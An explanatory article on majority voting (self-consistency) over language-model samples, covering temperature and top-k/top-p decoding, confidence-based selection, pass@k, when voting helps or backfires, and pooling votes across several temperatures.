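# Majority voting over samples from several decoding settings, compared with choosing answers by model confidence

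## Sampling, decoding settings and two ways to choose an answer

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually generates text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. One common way to choose an answer is a majority vote, which runs the model many times and returns the most frequent answer, even if fewer than half the runs give it (strictly speaking, a plurality). Another is to choose by confidence, using the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text as it generates an answer. A high probability may indicate that the answer is correct. The two methods can select different answers, and neither needs an answer key or a second model to check them.

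### From scores to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. A decoding program then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the network computes new logits for the next position. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum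 of their log-probabilities.

Temperature controls how much more probable the leading tokens are than the rest. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent at $T=1$. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 87 per cent, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to 51 per cent. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, but as $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 per cent. This limit is greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. The resulting response is not necessarily the most probable one overall.

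Sampling from the full vocabulary can select implausible tokens. If these tokens together hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) supposes, a response of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and the model has to continue from it. Two settings exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In the example above, at $T=1$, top-k with $k=2$ and top-p with $p=0.9$ both drop the third token, which raises the first token's probability to 73 per cent.

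Top-k and top-p behave differently as the shape of the distribution changes. After "The capital of France is", one token holds nearly all the probability, so top-k with $k=40$ still keeps 39 poor candidates, while top-p may keep only one token. At the start of a story, probability can be spread over many tokens, and a fixed $k$ may exclude good openings. Programs can combine all these settings, usually applying temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. A decoding configuration is one fixed set of these settings, and a sample is one complete response generated under it, including the reasoning and final answer.

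When a model answers a question with one right answer only once, randomness can lower accuracy. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. Greedy decoding got 13.9 per cent right, top-p sampling 13.0 and top-k sampling 9.1. Temperature sampling did better than greedy decoding, at 16.3 per cent, though the settings for every method were tuned to the dataset. In the chat version of the same model, the differences nearly disappeared, with greedy decoding at 24.8 per cent and all the sampling methods between 23 and 26. The chat model's probabilities were much more concentrated, so the choice of decoding method made less difference.

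### Why two runs give different answers

A random draw works as if the token probabilities were laid end to end along a line of length 1. The program picks a random point on the line and writes the token whose segment contains it. Two runs use different random points, so sooner or later they write different tokens, and from then on the network is computing logits for two different texts. An error in the second line of a calculation can change everything after it. Sampling also rarely reproduces the greedy text. If the most probable token had a probability of 45 per cent at each of ten steps, only about one run in 2,900 would pick it every time.

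Greedy decoding has no random draw, but its output can still vary in practice. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the order of additions affects the rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explains that this order can change with the number of requests a server processes together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) points out that when two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example with Qwen3-8B in which the greedy output for a prompt run alone differed from token 58 onward when the prompt was run in a batch of eight identical copies. Three other batches matched the original output exactly. This example covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show how common such changes are. *Understanding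 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found almost no variation across 12 hardware and batch settings when the arithmetic used 32-bit numbers. Voting methods get their variety from sampling and don't depend on these rounding differences.

Users of the newest commercial models have lost much of their control over decoding settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the options that return token log-probabilities from any request with reasoning switched on, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values produce an error. For the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page permits a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99, or no setting at all. Developers can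 still take a vote over repeated runs of these models, but they cannot use several temperatures, and with the two OpenAI models they also cannot use token probabilities to measure confidence. Anyone running a model with downloadable weights can vary the temperature and read the token probabilities.

### Extracting the answer

Two samples almost never match word for word, so the program has to reduce each one to a short final answer before voting. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, did this with a fixed phrase. Their prompt contained worked examples, each with a few sentences of reasoning followed by "The answer is" and the result, and the models copied the format. A parser then took the first number after the phrase for arithmetic questions and the whole string after it for commonsense questions.

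Self-consistency is the standard name for sampling several chains of reasoning and taking a majority vote over their final answers. In one example problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, the model PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled response computed 60 − 20 − 15, and another worked out that the second stop came at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The parser returns 25 for both, so each counts as a vote for 25. If $a_i$ is the answer from sample $i$ of $m$, the vote returns the answer $a$ with the largest count $\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$, where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise.

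### Vote or confidence

Vote share, or agreement, is the fraction of samples that give the winning answer. A confidence score applies to a single response, and is either computed from the token probabilities or a rating that the model gives its own answer. People use confidence scores in two different ways.

The first is highest-confidence selection, which returns the answer of the sample with the best score, however few other samples agree with it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tried this on 164 Python programming problems with Codex-S, an early OpenAI model for writing code. A single sample solved 37.7 per cent of the problems. Generating 100 samples and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token raised this to 44.5 per cent. With the related model Codex-12B, picking by the sum of the log-probabilities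 instead of the average could do slightly worse than picking at random. A simple vote would not have worked here, because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

In the second use, the system generates a single response and accepts it if the score clears some threshold. Otherwise it might decline to answer, hand the question to a person or draw more samples. This requires a score that separates questions the model tends to get right from questions it tends to get wrong (cross-question discrimination). Picking among samples requires a correct sample to outscore an incorrect sample of the same question (within-question discrimination). A score can be excellent at one and useless at the other. For example, a score of 0.9 for every response to an easy question and 0.5 for every response to a hard one would be a good guide to which questions need a second look, but would not help choose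 which of ten responses to return. Scores built from token probabilities directly measure how likely the text was, not whether it is true, so whether they are good at either task has to be tested.

### Three measures of accuracy

The table shows ten samples for Henry's bike trip, where the correct answer is 25. The answers and confidence scores are invented for illustration.

| Sample | Answer | Correct | Confidence score |
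|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | yes | 0.81 |
| 2 | 40 | no | 0.93 |
| 3 | 25 | yes | 0.88 |
| 4 | 45 | no | 0.72 |
| 5 | 40 | no | 0.79 |
| 6 | 25 | yes | 0.90 |
| 7 | 5 | no | 0.64 |
| 8 | 40 | no | 0.85 |
| 9 | 25 | yes | 0.77 |
| 10 | 45 | no | 0.69 |

Single-sample accuracy is the probability that one sample is correct. Four of the ten are, so the estimate is 40 per cent.

Majority-vote accuracy at $k$ samples is the probability that a vote over $k$ samples returns the correct answer. With all ten samples, the correct answer, 25, gets four votes and 40 gets three, so the vote is right with a vote share of only 0.4. Smaller votes are less reliable. Of the 120 ways to choose three samples from the ten, 40 include at least two samples with the answer 25, which then wins outright. Another 44 include one 25 and two different wrong answers, and 25 wins this three-way tie a third of the time if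 ties are broken at random. A three-sample vote is therefore right about 46 per cent of the time, not much better than the 40 per cent for a single sample. Highest-confidence selection from all ten returns sample 2, whose answer, 40, is wrong. It would have been right if the scores of samples 2 and 6 were swapped, so this table doesn't show which method is better in general.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating $n$ samples, counting the $c$ correct ones and computing

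$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each question, then averaging over the questions. The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ that contain no correct sample. For $n=10$, $c=4$ and $k=3$ it is 20 out of 120, which gives a pass@3 of 83 per cent. The tempting shortcut $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives 78 per cent, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Even the proper formula assumes independent samples and an $n$ that is fairly large relative to $k$, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for values of $k$ up to 100.

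A user could turn a pass@k of 83 per cent into 83 per cent accuracy only with a perfect checker, one that picks out a correct sample whenever there is one. Good unit tests come close to this for programming problems. With Codex-S, at least one of 100 samples passed the tests on 77.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 44.5 per cent when one sample was selected by log-probability. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, distinguish coverage, the chance that a correct response is among the samples, from aggregation quality, which determines whether the method finds it. Voting and highest-confidence selection are both methods of aggregation, and neither can return an answer that no sample contains. A vote can also fail even when the samples include the correct answer. If two of the 25s in the table were 40s, the vote over all ten would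 return 40, while pass@10 would still be 100 per cent.

### The original result

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in March 2022 and tested it on models from four families, with no extra training. For arithmetic, the prompt held eight worked examples, and each model generated 40 samples per question. PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-k set to 40. On GSM8K, a single greedy run answered 56.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and a majority vote over the samples answered 74.4 per cent correctly, averaged over ten repetitions. The gain depended heavily on the model, and UL2-20B rose only from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent.

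Comparing 40 runs with one is lopsided, so the controls matter as much as the headline result. On an early GPT-3 code model, Wang and colleagues drew the same number of samples for both methods and returned either the majority answer or the answer of the sample with the highest log-probability. Ranking by probability helped, but much less than voting did. They also tested whether 40 votes would help as much without sampling. With Google's LaMDA-137B, they shuffled the examples in the prompt 40 times, decoded greedily each time and took the majority answer. GSM8K accuracy rose from 17.1 to only 19.2 per cent, whereas voting over 40 sampled responses reached 27.7 per cent. Sampling evidently added a kind of variety that reordering the prompt did not.

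These results are dated. PaLM-540B got nearly half of GSM8K wrong in a single run, so voting had many errors to correct. The 17.9-point gain therefore doesn't show how much voting would help a model that rarely misses such questions.

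## Why a majority vote corrects some errors and locks in others

A majority vote samples many answers to a question and returns the most common one, without changing how often the model gives each answer. Adding samples makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong. Voting therefore corrects occasional errors when the correct answer is the most frequent, but locks in the error when a wrong answer is. The gain on a benchmark depends on how many questions are of each kind and how many samples the most frequent answer needs to win reliably.

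### Two possible answers

The simplest case is a yes-or-no question on which each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. A vote over an odd number $K$ of samples is right when more than half of them are, which has probability

$$P_K(p)=\sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K}\binom{K}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{K-j}$$

At $p=0.6$ and $K=5$, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct samples are 34.6, 25.9 and 7.8 per cent, so the vote is right 68 per cent of the time. Accuracy then rises slowly, reaching 75 per cent with 11 votes and passing 90 per cent only at 41. At $p=0.4$, the wrong answer has the 60 per cent share, so adding votes lowers accuracy, to 32 per cent with five votes and less than 10 per cent with 41.

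If a fair coin breaks ties, adding one vote to an odd number of votes does not improve accuracy. Liu (2026) points out in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that two votes are then exactly as accurate as one, and four exactly as accurate as three.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, says that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough jury almost always reaches the right verdict. If each is more likely to be wrong, the jury almost always reaches the wrong one. *Odds Law* (2026) gives bounds for a vote over $n$ independent samples, each right with probability $p$. The vote is right with probability at least $1-\exp(-2n(p-\tfrac12)^2)$ when $p$ is above one half, and at most $\exp(-2n(\tfrac12-p)^2)$ when $p$ is below one half. At exactly one half, the votes carry no information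 about the answer.

### Many possible answers

With more than two possible answers, the correct one wins if it gets more votes than any other single answer, even if that is less than half the total. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model is right 30 per cent of the time, and voting can still recover the correct answer if the model's errors are spread across different answers.

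Suppose nine samples vote, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being correct. If all the errors are the same wrong answer, the correct answer needs five votes to win, which it gets only 10 per cent of the time. If every error is different, two correct votes are enough, and at least two occur 80.4 per cent of the time. When only one vote is correct, all nine answers tie, and a random pick selects the correct one a ninth of the time, which raises the total to 82 per cent.

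For a vote of three there is an exact condition. Let $S$ be the probability that two samples of the question give the same answer, right or wrong. This is the sum of the squares of all the answers' probabilities. The correct answer wins with two or three votes, and it wins a third of the ties in which all three samples differ. Adding up these cases gives

$$P_3 = p\,(1+p-S)$$

so three votes are more accurate than one whenever $p$ is greater than $S$. The most common answer always meets this condition if the answers are not all equally likely, but a less common answer can meet it too. Suppose 30 per cent of samples are correct, 35 per cent share one wrong answer, and the rest are so scattered that they practically never repeat. Then $S$ is about 0.21, and three votes raise accuracy from 30 to nearly 33 per cent. With thousands of votes, the wrong answer almost always wins. A small trial can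 therefore suggest that voting helps on a question where a large vote would fail.

Evaluators who record only whether each sample was right cannot tell whether the wrong answers agree. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, describe drawing nine votes from a pool of 20 stored samples, eight of them correct. The vote is right 20.5 per cent of the time if the 12 wrong samples all agree and 97.8 per cent if they all differ. They also measured how much scattered errors help in practice, using stored outputs from 24 configurations of recent reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before answering. The questions came from competition mathematics and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Across 104 combinations of model and task, nine-vote accuracy exceeded the chance that more than half the votes were correct by a median of 5.8 percentage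 points. Scattered errors are evidently common, though most of the vote's successes still come from questions where the correct answer has an outright majority.

### Where a large vote ends up

As the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the model's most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, prove this with a bound on how fast it happens. Their paper is mainly about adding random noise to a model's logits, but the proof also covers ordinary temperature sampling. Let $A$ be the set of possible answers and $g$ the gap in probability between the most frequent answer and the runner-up. A vote over $K$ samples returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

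$$1-(|A|-1)\,e^{-Kg^2/2}$$

The proof compares the most frequent answer with one rival at a time. Each sample scores $+1$ if it gives the most frequent answer, $-1$ if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score per sample is at least $g$, and the rival gets at least as many votes as the most frequent answer only if the total score is zero or below. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value, the probability of this is at most $e^{-Kg^2/2}$. Adding this up over the $|A|-1$ rivals gives the bound.

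For a question with four options and a target of 95 per cent, the bound requires 91 samples if the gap is 0.3 and 819 if it is 0.1. The number is proportional to $1/g^2$, so a gap one third as wide requires nine times as many samples. The bound overestimates how many samples are needed. With two answers and a gap of 0.3 (shares of 65 and 35 per cent), it requires 67 samples, but the binomial formula reaches 95 per cent at 29. At a gap of 0.1, the bound gives 600, and the true number is about 270.

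The bound is even looser when the errors are spread over many wrong answers. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) replaces $g^2/2$ with $(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2$, where $p_1$ is the probability of the correct answer and $p_k$ that of a rival. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30 per cent and ten wrong answers have 7 per cent each. The first bound then requires 201 samples to guarantee a 95 per cent chance that the correct answer wins, and the second requires 67. The paper's theorem also shows that if some wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the chance that the correct one wins is at most $\exp(-K(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1})^2)$, which goes to zero as $K$ grows.

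Once a vote has found the most frequent answer, more samples can't improve it. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, used this to explain why voting accuracy levelled off while pass@k kept rising. By its own "very rough estimate", 64 samples can separate the top two answers if the gap between them is about 0.25. Pass@k keeps improving because rare answers eventually turn up. A correct answer with a probability of 2 per cent has a 73 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples and a more than 99 per cent chance in 256, but almost no chance of winning a vote against a common error. Voting accuracy levels off in recent models too. When Gui and colleagues went from 9 votes to 17 on SuperGPQA, the average gain was between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

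### Shared mistakes

The jury theorem needs the probability of a correct answer on each question, whereas a benchmark score is an average over questions. A model that scores 60 per cent would therefore not necessarily reach 90 per cent with 41 votes, as it would if every question had a 60 per cent chance of a correct answer. Samples of a single question are independent draws as long as the model, prompt and settings stay fixed and no run has access to another's output. But they all come from the same model, with the same gaps in knowledge and the same tendency towards certain mistakes. If one sample gets a question wrong, another sample of that question is therefore more likely than average to be wrong too.

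Liu compares two benchmarks with the same average accuracy. In the first, the model has the same chance of answering each question correctly. In the second, it always gets some questions right and the rest wrong. The table below shows both for yes-or-no questions with an average accuracy of 60 per cent, and its last row adds a third benchmark that mixes fairly easy and fairly hard questions.

| Questions in the benchmark | 1 sample | 3 votes | 5 votes | 41 votes | Limit |
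|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have $p=0.6$ | 60.0 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 90.3 | 100 |
| 60% always right, 40% always wrong | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60 |
| Half have $p=0.9$, half have $p=0.3$ | 60.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 50.2 | 50 |

The limit is the share of questions with $p$ above one half, plus half the share with $p$ exactly one half. In the third benchmark this limit is below the single-sample accuracy, so voting lowers accuracy at every size. Accuracy rises with the number of samples in the first benchmark but falls in the third. The third is therefore a counterexample to a common claim, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists as a property of self-consistency, that accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of samples.

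Running each question twice often reveals differences between these benchmarks that a single run cannot. Liu shows that, for a given pattern of paired results on yes-or-no questions, three votes are certain to beat one if pairs with exactly one correct run are more than twice as common as pairs with none. The first benchmark meets this condition, with shares of 48 and 16 per cent, but the third does not, with 30 and 25 per cent. The difference between benchmarks can also affect how models rank. In tests on two sets of yes-or-no language questions, Liu found a model that was less accurate than another on a single run but more accurate once both used voting.

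### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that voting accuracy with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already fairly old, first rose with the number of samples and then fell on several multiple-choice benchmarks. One was AVERITEC, where the model decides whether the evidence on a claim supports it, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. On 500 of these claims, accuracy rose and then fell as the vote grew from 2 samples to 1,000.

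They explain the curve as a mixture of easy questions, where the most common answer is correct, and hard ones, where the most common answer is wrong. In one easy example from AVERITEC, 67 per cent of samples were correct. In a hard one, 34 per cent were correct and 56 per cent gave the same wrong answer. The bound from Nguyen and colleagues puts the accuracy of a majority vote over 100 samples at no more than 7 per cent on the hard question, compared with 34 per cent for a single sample.

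The average rises first if the easy questions settle faster than the hard ones. Take a benchmark of yes-or-no questions in which 70 per cent have $p=0.85$ and 30 per cent have $p=0.4$. A single sample scores 71.5 per cent. Three votes score 76.3, five 77.7 and seven 77.8, because the easy questions quickly approach 100 per cent while the hard ones decline slowly. After that, the easy questions have little left to gain and the hard ones keep sinking. Accuracy drops to 72.9 per cent at 41 votes and heads towards 70, which is worse than not voting at all. When there is such a peak, Chen, Davis and colleagues give its position as

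$$K^*=2\,\frac{\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of easy questions and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of a correct sample on easy and hard questions. Here it gives 6.6, in line with the peak at seven. Real benchmarks have more than two levels of difficulty, so in practice they fit a curve to each question instead.

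Stronger models can show the same decline. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with votes of up to 30 samples. Average accuracy fell when votes used more than 15 samples. On two of the problems, accuracy rose with larger votes and then levelled off, but on problem 3 the model gave the wrong answer "2" more often than the correct answer "4", and accuracy kept dropping. This shows that a capable model can consistently prefer a wrong answer, though three problems with five trials each are too few to show how often this happens.

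### How often voting hurts: the GPQA Diamond study

The average curve can hide what happens to individual questions. A question backfires if a vote over 64 samples is less accurate on it than a single sample. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted such questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. The study used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Neither is a reasoning model, though both wrote out some working before answering. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from each model, using one fixed prompt and a temperature of 0.7, and dropped the roughly 1 per cent of samples from which the program could not extract an answer.

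Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions, then registered predictions before analysing the other 151. One prediction was that at least a third of the questions would backfire for both models. Of the 151 held-out questions, 60.3 per cent backfired for Qwen and 65.6 per cent for Llama. The table gives the results for all 198 questions.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that backfired | 56.6% | 65.7% |
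| 95% confidence interval | 49.5 to 63.6% | 59.1 to 71.7% |
| Average accuracy, single sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average for both models. This is possible because the typical gain is much larger than the typical loss. Imagine ten questions. On six, the model is right 10 per cent of the time, and a vote over many samples lowers that to zero. On two, it is right 55 per cent of the time, and the vote raises that to 100. On the last two, it is always right. Voting lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions, yet average accuracy rises from 37 to 40 per cent.

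The definition of a backfire is also easy to meet. A question backfires whenever the vote over all its samples is wrong and at least one sample is right. Llama's accuracy of 31.3 per cent means that its vote was wrong on 136 questions, and 130 of these count as backfires, since only six had no correct sample. A question with one correct sample out of 64 counts as much as one that loses 46 points. For a weak model on a hard test, the backfire rate is therefore close to the vote's error rate and is a poor measure of how much accuracy voting loses. The average is more useful to someone who needs one answer per question and can't tell in advance which questions will backfire.

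The averages are less encouraging on the held-out questions. Qwen's accuracy there was 31.8 per cent with or without voting, so its overall gain came from the 47 exploratory questions, which were easier. Llama improved from 25.2 to 30.5 per cent, but it started at about the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, so Bahuguna treats Qwen as the stronger demonstration.

Backfires were most common in chemistry, at 66.7 per cent for Qwen and 68.8 per cent for Llama. In physics the rates were 50.0 and 67.4 per cent. Biology had the lowest rates, 36.8 and 42.1 per cent, but only 19 questions. The study's data don't explain these differences. GPQA's wrong options are meant to be plausible, so errors may concentrate on one of them more than they would on an open-ended question.

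Bahuguna checked whether small choices in the analysis could have produced the result. Qwen's count ranged only from 109 to 113 of the 198 questions when the tie-breaking method changed. Three of the exploratory questions had leaked into the held-out set, too few to matter against a threshold of one third. The larger limitation is that the study used only one benchmark and two small models, when much stronger models are now available.

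The study also qualifies the account of Chen, Davis and colleagues. Difficulty on GPQA Diamond is very uneven for these models. Qwen's accuracy varies between questions 25.5 times as much as it would if all were equally hard. Yet the average curve on the held-out questions stayed within about half a point and didn't fall. Accuracy rises and then falls only if easy and hard questions are mixed in the right proportions.

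Bahuguna tried to predict whether voting would help or hurt on a given question, using agreement among the first few samples, the average uncertainty of the tokens, and the answer-token margin. None of these measures predicted it well enough to be useful.

### Do reasoning models make the same mistakes?

Bahuguna could not test reasoning models within the study's budget. Althoubi (2026) tested them in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. Althoubi drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong samples for the same question gave the same wrong answer.

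Reasoning made wrong answers match each other more often in all ten comparisons. On GPQA Diamond, the rate rose from 65 to 77 per cent for the smaller model and from 61 to 74 per cent for the larger one. Among questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, the rate still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. The increase is therefore probably not just a result of reasoning leaving the hardest questions unsolved. Matching errors are harder to outvote, which makes voting less effective.

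At the same time, reasoning reduced the share of questions with fewer than half the samples correct. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, this share fell from 47.0 to 33.9 per cent. Averaged over the ten comparisons, it fell from 36.9 to 13.6 per cent. A correct answer with three votes out of eight can still win, so these figures are not backfire rates, but they do suggest that backfires would be less common with reasoning switched on.

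The two effects roughly cancelled out. Althoubi also tested other models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Voting turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 0.2 per cent of the questions where most samples were already correct.

When a reasoning model's majority vote is wrong, often none of the samples is correct. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 recent competition problems and took votes over 16 samples. The vote was right 78.4 per cent of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7 per cent of the time. So only 43 per cent of the wrong votes had a correct answer among their samples (confidence interval 32 to 56 per cent).

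Asking the same model again didn't help much either. Ma and Zhang generated eight more responses per question and replaced the original answer only if at least five of them agreed on a different one. This rarely happened, and seven or more never agreed on a different answer. They then had the models write programs to solve the problems, ran the programs and applied the same five-out-of-eight rule to the outputs. This corrected 2.8 wrong votes per 100 cases and made 0.7 right ones wrong. Requiring six outputs to agree still corrected 2.6 per 100 and made no right votes wrong.

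## Drawing the votes from several decoding settings

Every vote described so far drew its samples from one decoding configuration. A program can also divide its samples among several configurations, such as three temperatures, and count all the answers together. This pooled vote helps when the user doesn't know which temperature suits a question, but it usually needs many more samples than a vote at the best temperature. Most of the evidence for mixing temperatures comes from pass@k, which assumes a perfect checker, rather than from votes.

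### What a pooled vote converges to

The probability of an answer under one configuration is the total probability of all the responses that end in it, as *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines it. Call this $P_j(a)$ for answer $a$ and configuration $j$. If a program draws $n_j$ of its $N$ samples from configuration $j$, the expected vote share of $a$ is

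$$\bar P(a)=\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,P_j(a)$$

This is the weighted average of the answer's probabilities across the settings. As $N$ grows, the vote shares approach these averages, so a large pooled vote returns the answer with the highest average probability. Similarly, a large vote at one setting returns that setting's most frequent answer.

The next table gives invented probabilities for one question. The remaining probability is spread over so many other answers that none of them can win.

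| Temperature | Correct answer | Main wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| High | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Pool of all three | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

A majority vote over many samples returns the wrong answer at the low temperature, but the correct one when the samples are drawn equally from the three temperatures. The pool's gap is a third as large as the gap at the medium or high temperature, so it needs about nine times as many samples to be as reliable.

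A rough formula gives the actual numbers. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the correct and the wrong answer and $g=p-q$, the correct answer has a 95 per cent chance of leading after about

$$N\approx 2.7\,\frac{p+q-g^2}{g^2}$$

votes. This comes to about 210 votes at the medium temperature, 160 at the high one and 1,860 for the pool. The high temperature needs fewer than the medium one, despite the equal gap, because fewer of its votes go to the two leading answers and the difference between them is less noisy. The same approximation gives the chance that the correct answer beats the wrong one for a fixed number of votes:

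| Votes | Low | Medium | High | One temperature picked at random | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28% | 73% | 76% | 59% | 58% |
| 300 | 3% | 97% | 99% | 67% | 75% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 98% |

Anyone who knows that the medium temperature works should use it alone. Someone who doesn't know could pick one of the three settings at random, but would have a one-in-three chance of picking one where more samples only make the wrong answer more certain. Pooling votes from all three removes that risk, but with 30 votes the pool is no better than the random pick.

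Pooling can also make the result worse, because one very bad setting can outweigh two good ones. The pool's gap between the correct answer and a given rival is the average of the gaps at each setting. If the low temperature gave the correct answer 30 per cent of the time and the wrong one 60 per cent, the pool would return the wrong answer, by 40 per cent to 37 per cent, even though the medium and high temperatures both favour the correct one.

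A pooled vote can beat a vote at any single setting when the settings favour different wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 40 per cent at two temperatures. One temperature gives wrong answer A 45 per cent of the time and wrong answer B 10 per cent, and the other does the reverse. A large vote at either temperature picks a wrong answer. If the pool takes equal numbers of samples from both, A and B each have a probability of only 27.5 per cent, so the correct answer wins. This can't happen on a yes-or-no question, because there is only one wrong answer.

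### One vote per setting

A two-stage vote finds the most frequent answer at each setting and then gives each setting one vote. It would correctly answer the question on which the low temperature favours the wrong answer by 60 to 30, because the medium and high temperatures outvote the low one two to one. With the original probabilities, it picks the correct answer about 59 per cent of the time with 30 samples in total, 81 per cent with 300 and almost always with 3,000. This is at least as accurate as the pool.

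The two-stage vote can go wrong because it ignores how large each majority is. Suppose the wrong answer wins by 42 votes to 40 at both the low and medium temperatures, and the correct answer wins by 60 to 20 at the high temperature. The two-stage vote would choose the wrong answer, while pooling all the votes would choose the correct one. Pooling is better than the two-stage vote when many settings are slightly wrong, but worse when a few are badly wrong. A user can't tell which case applies without an answer key.

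Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, use a two-stage vote to decide when to stop sampling. Each round adds one new response at every temperature. The program then checks whether the most frequent answer at each temperature has at least 80 per cent of that temperature's votes. If so, it compares these answers across temperatures and stops if they are all the same (a threshold of 1.0). Otherwise, it runs another round. On the question in the first table, no answer has more than half the votes at any temperature, so sampling would normally continue to the limit.

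The program returns the samples and doesn't choose a final answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's most common answer is not always correct, and use the vote only to identify easy questions that need no more samples. Compared with drawing the full number of samples at every temperature, their method reduced computation by 27 to 46 per cent on average, depending on the model. Part of this reduction came from leaving out temperatures 0.1 to 0.3, which are a quarter of the twelve they had sampled heavily. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the reduction on competition mathematics was exactly 25.0 per cent, so early stopping evidently contributed nothing.

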